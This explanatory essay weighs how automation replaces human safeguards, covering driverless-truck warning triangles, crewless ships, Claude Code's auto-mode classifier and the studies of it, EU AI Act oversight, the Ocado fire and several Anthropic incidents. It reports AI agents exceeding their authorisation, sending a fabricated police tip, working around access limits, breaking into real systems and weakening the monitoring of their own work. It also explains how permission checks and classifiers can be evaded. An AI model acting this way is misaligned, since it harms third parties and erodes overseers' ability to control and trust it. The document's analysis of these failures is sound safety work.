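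The agency's method revealed these side benefits, but mainly because outsiders could comment. A factory that removes a fence or a scanner at night usually has no such procedure. It could identify some of the device's side benefits by asking cleaners, maintenance staff and neighbours what the device does for them.

### Warning triangles that nobody can set out

Nobody can dismiss warning triangles as unnecessary on a driverless truck, because the people they protect are still on the road. The rule appears in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). Within ten minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, the driver has to place three warning devices:

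- about 10 feet (3 metres) from the truck on the traffic side, towards approaching traffic
- about 100 feet (30 metres) from the truck in the same direction
- about 100 feet from the truck in the opposite direction

If a truck stops within 500 feet (150 metres) of a bend, the crest of a hill or another obstruction, the driver places a warning device 100 to 500 feet from the truck, toward the obstruction, so that approaching drivers can see the warning before they see the truck.

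In 2023 Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and Waymo, which then had a trucking division, asked FMCSA to let them use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The exemption would have covered every company with Level 4 trucks, which drive themselves without human help under defined conditions. By law, FMCSA may grant an exemption only if it would probably be at least as safe as following the rule.

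FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) denied the exemption requested by Waymo and Aurora, which had submitted two studies. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half of them by day and half at night. Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas motorway and used sensors to record whether passing vehicles, more than 7,000 in total, slowed down or moved over.

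FMCSA found several weaknesses in them:

- **No comparison without a device.** Neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles, so drivers may simply have reacted to the truck.
- **Mixed results.** In Aurora's study, a slightly higher share of drivers responded to the beacons overall, but triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting.
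- **Little testing time.** Aurora tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total.
- **Gentle bends.** One of Aurora's curves appeared to have a speed limit of 75 miles per hour (121 km/h), so it can't have been sharp.
- **Human operation.** A person apparently switched on the lights in both studies, which therefore did not test whether an automated truck would do so.

FMCSA was most worried by a result from a bend on the test track. By day, 9 of 12 drivers noticed and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with all 12 for the truck with triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse, but the groups were small. If the devices were equally good, all three misses would still fall in the beacon group about one time in nine. The study gives a reason to test beacons on bends, but doesn't settle whether they are worse there.

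A stronger argument for warning triangles is that they can be placed closer to approaching drivers than beacons on the cab. At 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), a car travels about 95 feet every second. On a truck with a 53-foot trailer, the cab is roughly 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear doors. A triangle 100 feet behind the trailer is therefore about 160 feet closer to approaching drivers than the beacons, which gives them about 1.7 seconds more warning. A triangle 500 feet back gives them almost six. On a straight road, a bright light high on the cab can make up for this because drivers see it from far away, but a brighter light doesn't help if a hill or a wooded bend hides the cab.

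Triangles have a serious drawback too, because the driver may take up to ten minutes to place them. In Aurora's study, about 55 vehicles passed each minute, so some 550 could pass a truck before the last triangle was in place. The companies said that beacons would come on immediately. The driver also has to walk beside fast traffic to set out triangles.

The two agencies treated missing evidence in opposite ways because only one of the safeguards still had its original purpose. The glazing standard had lost its stated purpose in occupantless vehicles, and nobody could show that it had the possible side benefit of helping pedestrians, so NHTSA removed it for those vehicles. FMCSA kept the triangles because they still had the purpose for which it required them and nobody could show that beacons were as good.

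### From denial to a five-year exemption

The companies challenged the denial in court. According to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), in October 2025 they reached a settlement with the Trump administration that gave Aurora a limited waiver, on condition that it collect data. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026) extended the arrangement for three months from 10 January 2026. FMCSA would then reissue the waiver unless, for example, Aurora broke its terms or the agency found a safety deficiency.

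Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) summarises the new evidence. In the first three months of the waiver, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles (800,000 kilometres), and their beacons were on for nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving its trucks while they were stopped with the beacons on.

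The mileage is weak evidence about beacons, which matter only when a truck has stopped. Ten hours without a collision is also too short a record to show whether beacons are better or worse than triangles. By a standard statistical rule, an event that hasn't happened in ten hours could still have a true rate as high as three in ten hours (with 95% confidence), and nobody expects cars to hit stopped trucks nearly that often. The record is more useful as evidence that the lights switch on and stay on.

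Apart from this record, Aurora relied on the same two studies from 2022. OOIDA objected that the studies did not cover the range of bends, hills, weather, trailers and emergencies that trucks encounter. It also argued that a simple device is most valuable when complex systems fail. Land Line reports that in 2023 OOIDA had complained that the companies offered no backup if a failure disabled the lights, whereas triangles and flares would still work. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since OOIDA represents drivers whose work these trucks could replace and Aurora wants to expand from 109 trucks to thousands within five years. Many of the 364 public comments came from truck drivers who opposed the exemption.

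In October 2026, FMCSA approved beacons instead of warning triangles for certain Level 4 autonomous trucks. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the terms, which run from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. The terms address some of the agency's earlier objections better than others.

| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | Terms of the 2026 exemption |
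|---|---|
| Companies could choose almost any arrangement of lights | Amber lights facing both ways, with set mounting points and brightness |
| No evidence on how companies would deal with electrical failure | Redundant power supply |
| No proof that lights would come on in time | Beacons on as soon as possible, within five minutes at most, together with the hazard lights |
| Too little monitoring | Annual reports, and notice of certain accidents within five days |
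| Too many unknown companies | Still open to other companies, if they notify FMCSA and show that they meet the conditions |
| Weak evidence on bends and hills | FMCSA accepts Aurora's studies and test data in combination with the new conditions |

The exemption doesn't cover trucks carrying passengers or hazardous materials, and it applies only where the company has validated the truck's automated driving. FMCSA concluded that the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, and pointed out that with beacons, drivers don't have to step into traffic. In 2024 it had given this benefit no weight, because the companies were asking about trucks with no driver aboard. The benefit is real if the alternative is keeping a person in every truck just to set out triangles.

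*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that trucking companies developing the technology welcomed the decision, while OOIDA questioned its safety. OOIDA's point about failures is still partly valid, because a second power supply helps if the first one fails, but not if the cab is on fire or the truck is lying on its side. In those cases, a driver who escaped unhurt could still carry a triangle up the road.

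The case for the exemption remains weakest on bends. A driverless truck could sometimes avoid the problem by rolling on to a straight stretch, perhaps another 500 feet. FMCSA could also ask for the annual reports to list stops near bends and hills separately, with near misses as well as crashes. As the fleet grows, these data would be far more informative than the first ten hours. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation also plans regulations for driverless trucks, so evidence from the exemption could still influence a permanent rule.

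### A ship that cannot rescue anyone

Ship crews protect other people at sea as well as themselves. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires cargo ships to carry lifesaving equipment. A ship without a crew has nobody to wear lifejackets, just as a delivery robot has nobody for airbags to protect. But the ship's rescue boat is also meant for picking up people in distress, who may come from another vessel. A ship's master has a duty to help them when the ship is able to.

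Designers who considered only the people aboard would remove a crewless ship's rescue boat along with its lifejackets, even though the boat can also save people from other vessels. If they kept it, nobody would be there to launch it. The ship could still report a life raft, stay nearby and shelter it from the waves, but lifting an exhausted person out of the water usually takes people. Driverless cars raise a milder version of this problem, since US states generally require drivers involved in an injury crash to stop and give reasonable help. A driverless car can stop and call an ambulance, but it can't give first aid, such as pressing on a wound.

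The International Maritime Organization, which oversees SOLAS, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. A crewless ship could easily meet a rescue rule that required only whatever help the ship could give, because the less equipment it carried, the less it would have to do. Requiring equipment that survivors can use by themselves, such as climbing nets and rafts that the ship can release remotely, would preserve more of the protection, although an unconscious person in the water would still need someone to come and get them.

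## Human approval of AI agents' actions and what replaces it

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. Before an action that could do damage, it usually shows a permission prompt and waits for a person's approval, so someone has to stay at the computer. In its March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic complained that these prompts keep people from starting a large task and walking away.

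Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now sends most of these approval prompts to another AI model. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, and for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Whether it adequately replaces human approval depends on how well people were answering the prompts and on what information they had that the model lacks.

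### One command, two routes

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project that can exist both on the developer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a similar real case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a server.

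In Manual mode, Claude Code displays the command and waits for the developer to approve or refuse it. The developer will refuse if they read it closely enough to notice that it reaches the shared server, but they may just press Enter if they have already approved thirty harmless commands that morning.

In auto mode, the same command takes a longer route:

1. Claude Code compares it with the user's permission rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or demand a prompt. With a few exceptions, a matching rule settles the matter.
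2. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets through actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo those later. Deleting branches on a server is neither.
3. The command goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block it. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
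5. Claude Code runs the command, or returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the local branches. It should allow a command that the developer has specifically requested. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

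In the original design, the classifier received the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Excluding the explanations prevents them from leading the classifier to a bad decision. Excluding the contents guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. But these exclusions also prevent the classifier from checking some facts. If the developer says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier cannot check whose job that is.

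### What still works when nobody answers

Anthropic has the program enforce permission rules, whatever the model tries to do. Some of these rules apply even in "bypass" mode, which switches off both the permission prompts and the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the actions that no mode approves automatically, and the newer documentation gives more detail.

| Protection | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
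|---|---|---|
| Rules that forbid a command | Still block | Still block |
| Rules that demand a prompt | Still prompt | Still prompt |
| Check on deleting the home folder or another critical folder | Prompt, or refusal if nobody answers | The same, unless the user has turned it off |
| Review of other risky commands | By the classifier | None |
| Changes to protected files, such as the agent's own settings | Usually reviewed by the classifier | Run without asking |
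| Screening of incoming text for planted instructions | Yes | No protection |
| Return to manual approval after repeated blocks | Yes, if someone is there | No classifier blocks to count |

Auto mode also suspends some of the rules people wrote to avoid prompts. Many had let any Python script run without asking. A script can do almost anything, so under such a rule the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the classifier. Claude Code therefore sets aside the broad rules it recognises when auto mode starts and restores them when it ends. In the German survey of defeated machine safeguards, most people who had bridged a device for one task left it bridged for automatic operation, and this feature prevents the software equivalent. The protection is incomplete because, as Anthropic concedes, its list of dangerous rules can't cover everything. Narrower rules also stay in force, so a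 permitted command can run with a destructive option without being checked by the classifier. A stricter setting sends nearly every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) to the classifier.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026 Anthropic described this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. At that time, if nobody was there to ask, Claude Code ended the process, much as a dead-man's control stops a train. By November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code instead refused the action and carried on with the rest of the task when an unattended run reached the limit. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent trying to get around the classifier can also keep trying for the rest of the run.

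Other parts of the design treat the lack of a usable answer as a refusal. If the classifier doesn't return one, Claude Code blocks the action. When the agent tries to delete a critical folder, Claude Code asks for approval in the terminal and refuses the deletion if no one answers within two minutes. After three such prompts go unanswered, it refuses without asking. Unattended runs start in Manual mode by default, where any action that needs approval fails unless a rule or program set up in advance approves it.

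Claude Code's permission rules match the text of a command, so a rule that requires approval before "git push", which sends work to the server, doesn't apply if the command has an extra option in the middle. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation, such as "don't push", can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the command, so a user who wants to leave for the night should write such limits into the settings first.

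Few other safeguards remain in bypass mode. Anthropic advises using it only inside a container or virtual machine without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. But people also use it without this isolation, for convenience. Even users who isolate it can set a variable, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that also removes the prompt for critical folders.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

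Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts so far. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

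The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, from which the whole comparison follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the remaining 116 commands, raising the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

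The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, is a plausible reason for the decline. It cannot be the main reason for the low refusal rate, because even fresh testers let five out of six dangerous commands through, so shorter sessions would help only a little. Many of the testers may not have understood what the command would do, or not have expected a prompt to matter.

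The testers had nothing at stake because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when people interrupt that product less. Still, the gap is wide enough that a good deal of bias would not close it. If developers at their real work caught four times as large a share as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

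Anthropic also cites the 97% of prompts that users approve, but this is weaker evidence against prompts because most of the commands are probably harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The steps people take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, the realistic alternative to the classifier was often no review.

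### Flagged sessions and real mistakes

The company also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

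Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the share of them that end in serious harm can differ between two equally safe modes. In an invented example, people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode end in serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto sessions. Serious harm then occurs in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions.

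Users also chose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work where a mistake would count as serious. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence for that than the experiment with paid testers.

A smaller test from March 2026 comes closer to the mistakes agents make in practice. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees had wanted. The employee had refused each one, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

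The miss rate depends partly on how strict a company chooses to be. The quick first answer alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have mistakenly blocked about 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions (8.5%). Adding the slower second look reduced mistaken blocks to 40 (0.4%) but let more overreaching actions through. A company that runs agents at night, when nobody minds a delay, might prefer to use the first answer alone.

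In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push. The company called auto mode an improvement for people who skip prompts and "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully, a group that the August experiment suggests is small.

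Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, simulated deliberate attacks by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in its comparable mode. OpenAI released a new version of that mode soon afterwards. Claude's result is mostly due to the models themselves, since the attacks' average success rate was only 0.09% even without the classifier. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding agents' security that year, would like to believe the result but asks for more independent confirmation.

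### Limits that nobody wrote down

In independent tests, the classifier did much worse on ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the possible damage was not. Most of the actions that went too far got approval, and many actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

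Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the automatic checker approves this.

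Across these tasks, the checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the legitimate actions. None of the three checkers showed a statistically significant difference between its block rates for out-of-scope and legitimate actions. Their decisions also varied between runs. Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three runs.

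The researchers then looked for the information a checker would have needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. So they added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to a certain person and project, and submitted the same actions again.

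| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: before → after | Permitted actions blocked: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The added sentence changed the agents' behaviour even more than the checkers'. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Without the stated limits, each agent had made changes the user had not authorised in between 13 and 54 of the tasks.

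A developer's unwritten knowledge of a project may be the most important thing to replace when a person stops answering prompts. A developer who sees a colleague's name in a command knows that those files are off limits, even though nobody wrote that down, but the classifier has only the text. The paid testers in the August experiment also lacked this knowledge because the project wasn't theirs, so the experiment could not measure how much it matters.

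The tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates are weak evidence about everyday work. The researchers also took the added sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct, while a user in a hurry will forget something. Even so, writing down whose files an agent may touch takes little effort, and the instruction still works after the user has left.

### What other checkers see and decide

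Yang and colleagues also show that similar products differ in what they let the checker see. Qwen Code's checker works much like Claude Code's, with a quick first decision and a slower second one, and neither checker reads the output of the agent's commands. The Codex checker reads a shortened version of that output and can look up more information.

Reading that output helps when a command identifies a job only by number. Even with the limits stated, models that saw no output approved 60% of the attempts to cancel somebody else's job. When they saw the output, which shows who owns each job, they approved 4%. But an attacker could plant instructions in the same output, so a designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of wrong approvals. A program that looks up the owner and passes on nothing else might avoid most of this tradeoff.

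Codex's checker rates each action on how clearly the user authorised it and how much damage it could do. It can approve a poorly authorised action if it rates the potential damage low enough. In one run with the limits stated, the checker rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

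Using a more capable model as the checker did not solve the problem. In both Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same developer approved slightly more out-of-scope actions. In Claude Code the number fell from 10 of 24 to 1 because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Mistaken blocks in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The design failed safely, but an agent that can't do its work gives people a reason to switch the checker off.

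Some companies have a person review the doubtful cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine nine-tenths of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague over Slack. This reduces the number of prompts while still using human knowledge of the project, but sensitive actions have to wait or fail when no colleague is available, such as in the middle of the night.

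### Where review by people still works

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

A plan should get more attention because it arrives once, before the work starts, when the developer has not yet slipped into a routine. It also describes what the agent intends to do in ordinary language, which the developer can compare with what they wanted, whereas even a professional may find a shell command hard to interpret. Correcting the plan also avoids the extra work that a refusal halfway through would create.

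But a high rejection rate doesn't prove safety, because many users probably reject a plan when they would prefer another design. Nobody has measured how many dangerous plans they catch. An experiment like the one with the paid testers, with a harmful step hidden in a plan, would measure this. The figures support asking people about the goal and limits of a task, but they don't show that a person who approves a plan would have spotted a bad command among the hundred that follow.

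In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assignment, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, another saw only those a model flagged, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

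| | Approved every action | Model picked out actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who approved every action stopped 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two figures measure different things, since an unwanted lounge pass is less harmful than a destroyed database, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Still, the contrast suggests that people do better with a few prompts that describe consequences than with a long series of technical commands.

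The poor result for rules set in advance is more surprising. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and for 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. When they were later asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Part of the difference between the groups may be due to recruitment, because Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended. The preference for "ask" doesn't depend on that comparison, and it should worry anyone who plans to leave an agent alone, because someone still has to make the postponed decisions.

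Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, only slightly fewer than the 67% among everyone else. Reviewing the code does not make up for careless approval, because an action such as deleting a database leaves no trace in the code. People who had heard of an incident were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers accounted for how much they used agents.

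*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and the experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that so many people read requests carefully. The last finding suggests that people's attention would be better used if agents prompted them only for actions that can't be undone.

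Some of Anthropic's customers already work like this, according to Vorwerck, although a company's showcase of satisfied users is not a representative sample. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning, but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, an engineer checks each action by hand when the agent touches production systems. Leaving the agent to work overnight is safe partly because a person still reviews its changes the next morning, before they take effect.

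### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

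- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

The Act generally goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, by requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

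These duties were to apply to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed that year postponed the date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 14 imposes no duty on a developer who lets one work on a website overnight. It would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. The article does not require a person to approve every action, and a provider who offered only permission prompts could have trouble showing that the oversight was effective, because the paid testers caught so few dangerous commands. A classifier alone wouldn't be enough either, because the provider would still have to give a person the means to understand what the agent is doing and to stop it.

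A stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Knowing depends on monitoring, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

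## People who notice, report and refuse

Because people had deliberately built the monitoring that OpenAI's agents weakened, they could check whether it still worked. Much of the protection that people provide was never designed as a safeguard. For example, an operator hired to load parts may smell scorched oil, or a clerk paid to enter invoices may ask why one supplier has two bank accounts. Neither job description mentions safety, so a company that automates the job doesn't think of this as removing a safeguard.

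Analysts who follow the guidance written after Buncefield give no credit for occasional checks. They therefore give none for chance observations either, so the calculated risk doesn't rise when people leave, even though no one is left to notice a problem by chance.

### The fire at Andover

In the early hours of 5 February 2019, a robot caught fire in a warehouse of the online grocer Ocado at Andover, in southern England. Hundreds of robots ran across the top of two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and picked out the groceries stored below. Ocado had not designed the grids for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the night, partly from the company's camera footage.

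| Time | Minutes after ignition | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | 0 | Electrical arcing starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | 34 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | 45 | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon afterwards | – | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes |
| About 02:41 | About 60 | With the fire still burning, staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service |

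According to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, a faulty charging unit set a robot's plastic lid alight. The warehouse had a system that drew in air and tested it for early signs of fire, but it did not detect this one as designed, and an engineer was the first to spot the fire.

The staff then made matters worse by trying to put the fire out themselves before calling anyone. The fire grew significantly during the five minutes the sprinklers were off, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service says the shut-off was a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure. Firefighters fought the fire for four days, but it destroyed the whole building.

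Opinions differ on whether anyone could have saved the warehouse. BAFSA, the trade association for British companies that sell sprinklers, argues that sprinklers left running could have kept the fire small for many hours. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service wrote in its *Presentation* (2019), a follow-up two months after its first report, that it was "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". But the service was mainly judging its own firefighting, which began an hour after ignition, and it didn't analyse in either report what would have happened if staff had called at 02:15 and not shut off the sprinklers. The fire had also been burning for 45 minutes before any water fell, in a densely packed space that nobody could reach. The late call and the shut-off made the fire worse, but the evidence doesn't show that avoiding them would have saved the warehouse.

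The outcome might have been no worse if the building had been empty. Heat opens sprinklers whether or not anyone is there, and nobody would have turned them off. The engineer spotted the fire 11 minutes before the sprinklers came on, but staff didn't call for help until about 26 minutes after the engineer saw it. If the sprinklers had alerted the fire service automatically, as insurers recommend for unattended premises, the call would have gone out about 15 minutes earlier. Noticing a fire protects a building only if the person who notices it knows what to do next, and a rule to call for help first would have helped more here than a second engineer.

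Ocado planned to add heat sensors to the grid for goods stored at room temperature, as it already had on the chilled grid, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*. Sensors can detect a fire in the engineer's place, but someone still has to decide in advance what a warning will trigger.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

A fire eventually becomes visible to anyone in the building. An AI agent's mistake may leave nothing but a few lines in a log.

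At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on the company's account.

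Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had no general rule against submitting forms. A temporary worker given the same assignment would probably have known, without a rule, not to invent evidence in a murder case.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. For most of that time nobody at the company knew about the tip, so a stricter deadline for reporting incidents would have saved nine days at most.

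The police had not noticed either. The tip had gone to spam, for reasons they did not explain, and never reached a detective. That kept the harm small, but for Anthropic it was luck.

Late detection also lets an error repeat. If an agent does something like this once a week and the company finds out after 72 days, about ten more cases will have occurred by then. If the company finds out the next day, it can probably stop the agent before it happens again.

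The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip very well, since no restriction blocked the model.

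More serious incidents also stayed hidden. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and two of the organisations had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

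Anthropic found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the missing set in August while compiling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By then the fourth incident had gone undetected for at least six months.

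The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 to read all 481 million. But the scope of the automated search was wrong at first, and the gap was discovered because an outside organisation was going to receive the records. This is a single case, but it suggests that having to show records to someone else is useful even before they read them.

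*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added as a substitute for the colleague who looks over and asks what is going on. It monitors for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which is much faster than a search two months later. But it probably would not have flagged the police tip, because that model was supposed to be browsing real websites.

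Bot Mutiny reports that, for such cases, the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### How well people watch reliable machines

It is tempting to conclude that somebody should simply have been watching. Decades of research suggest that this would not have helped much.

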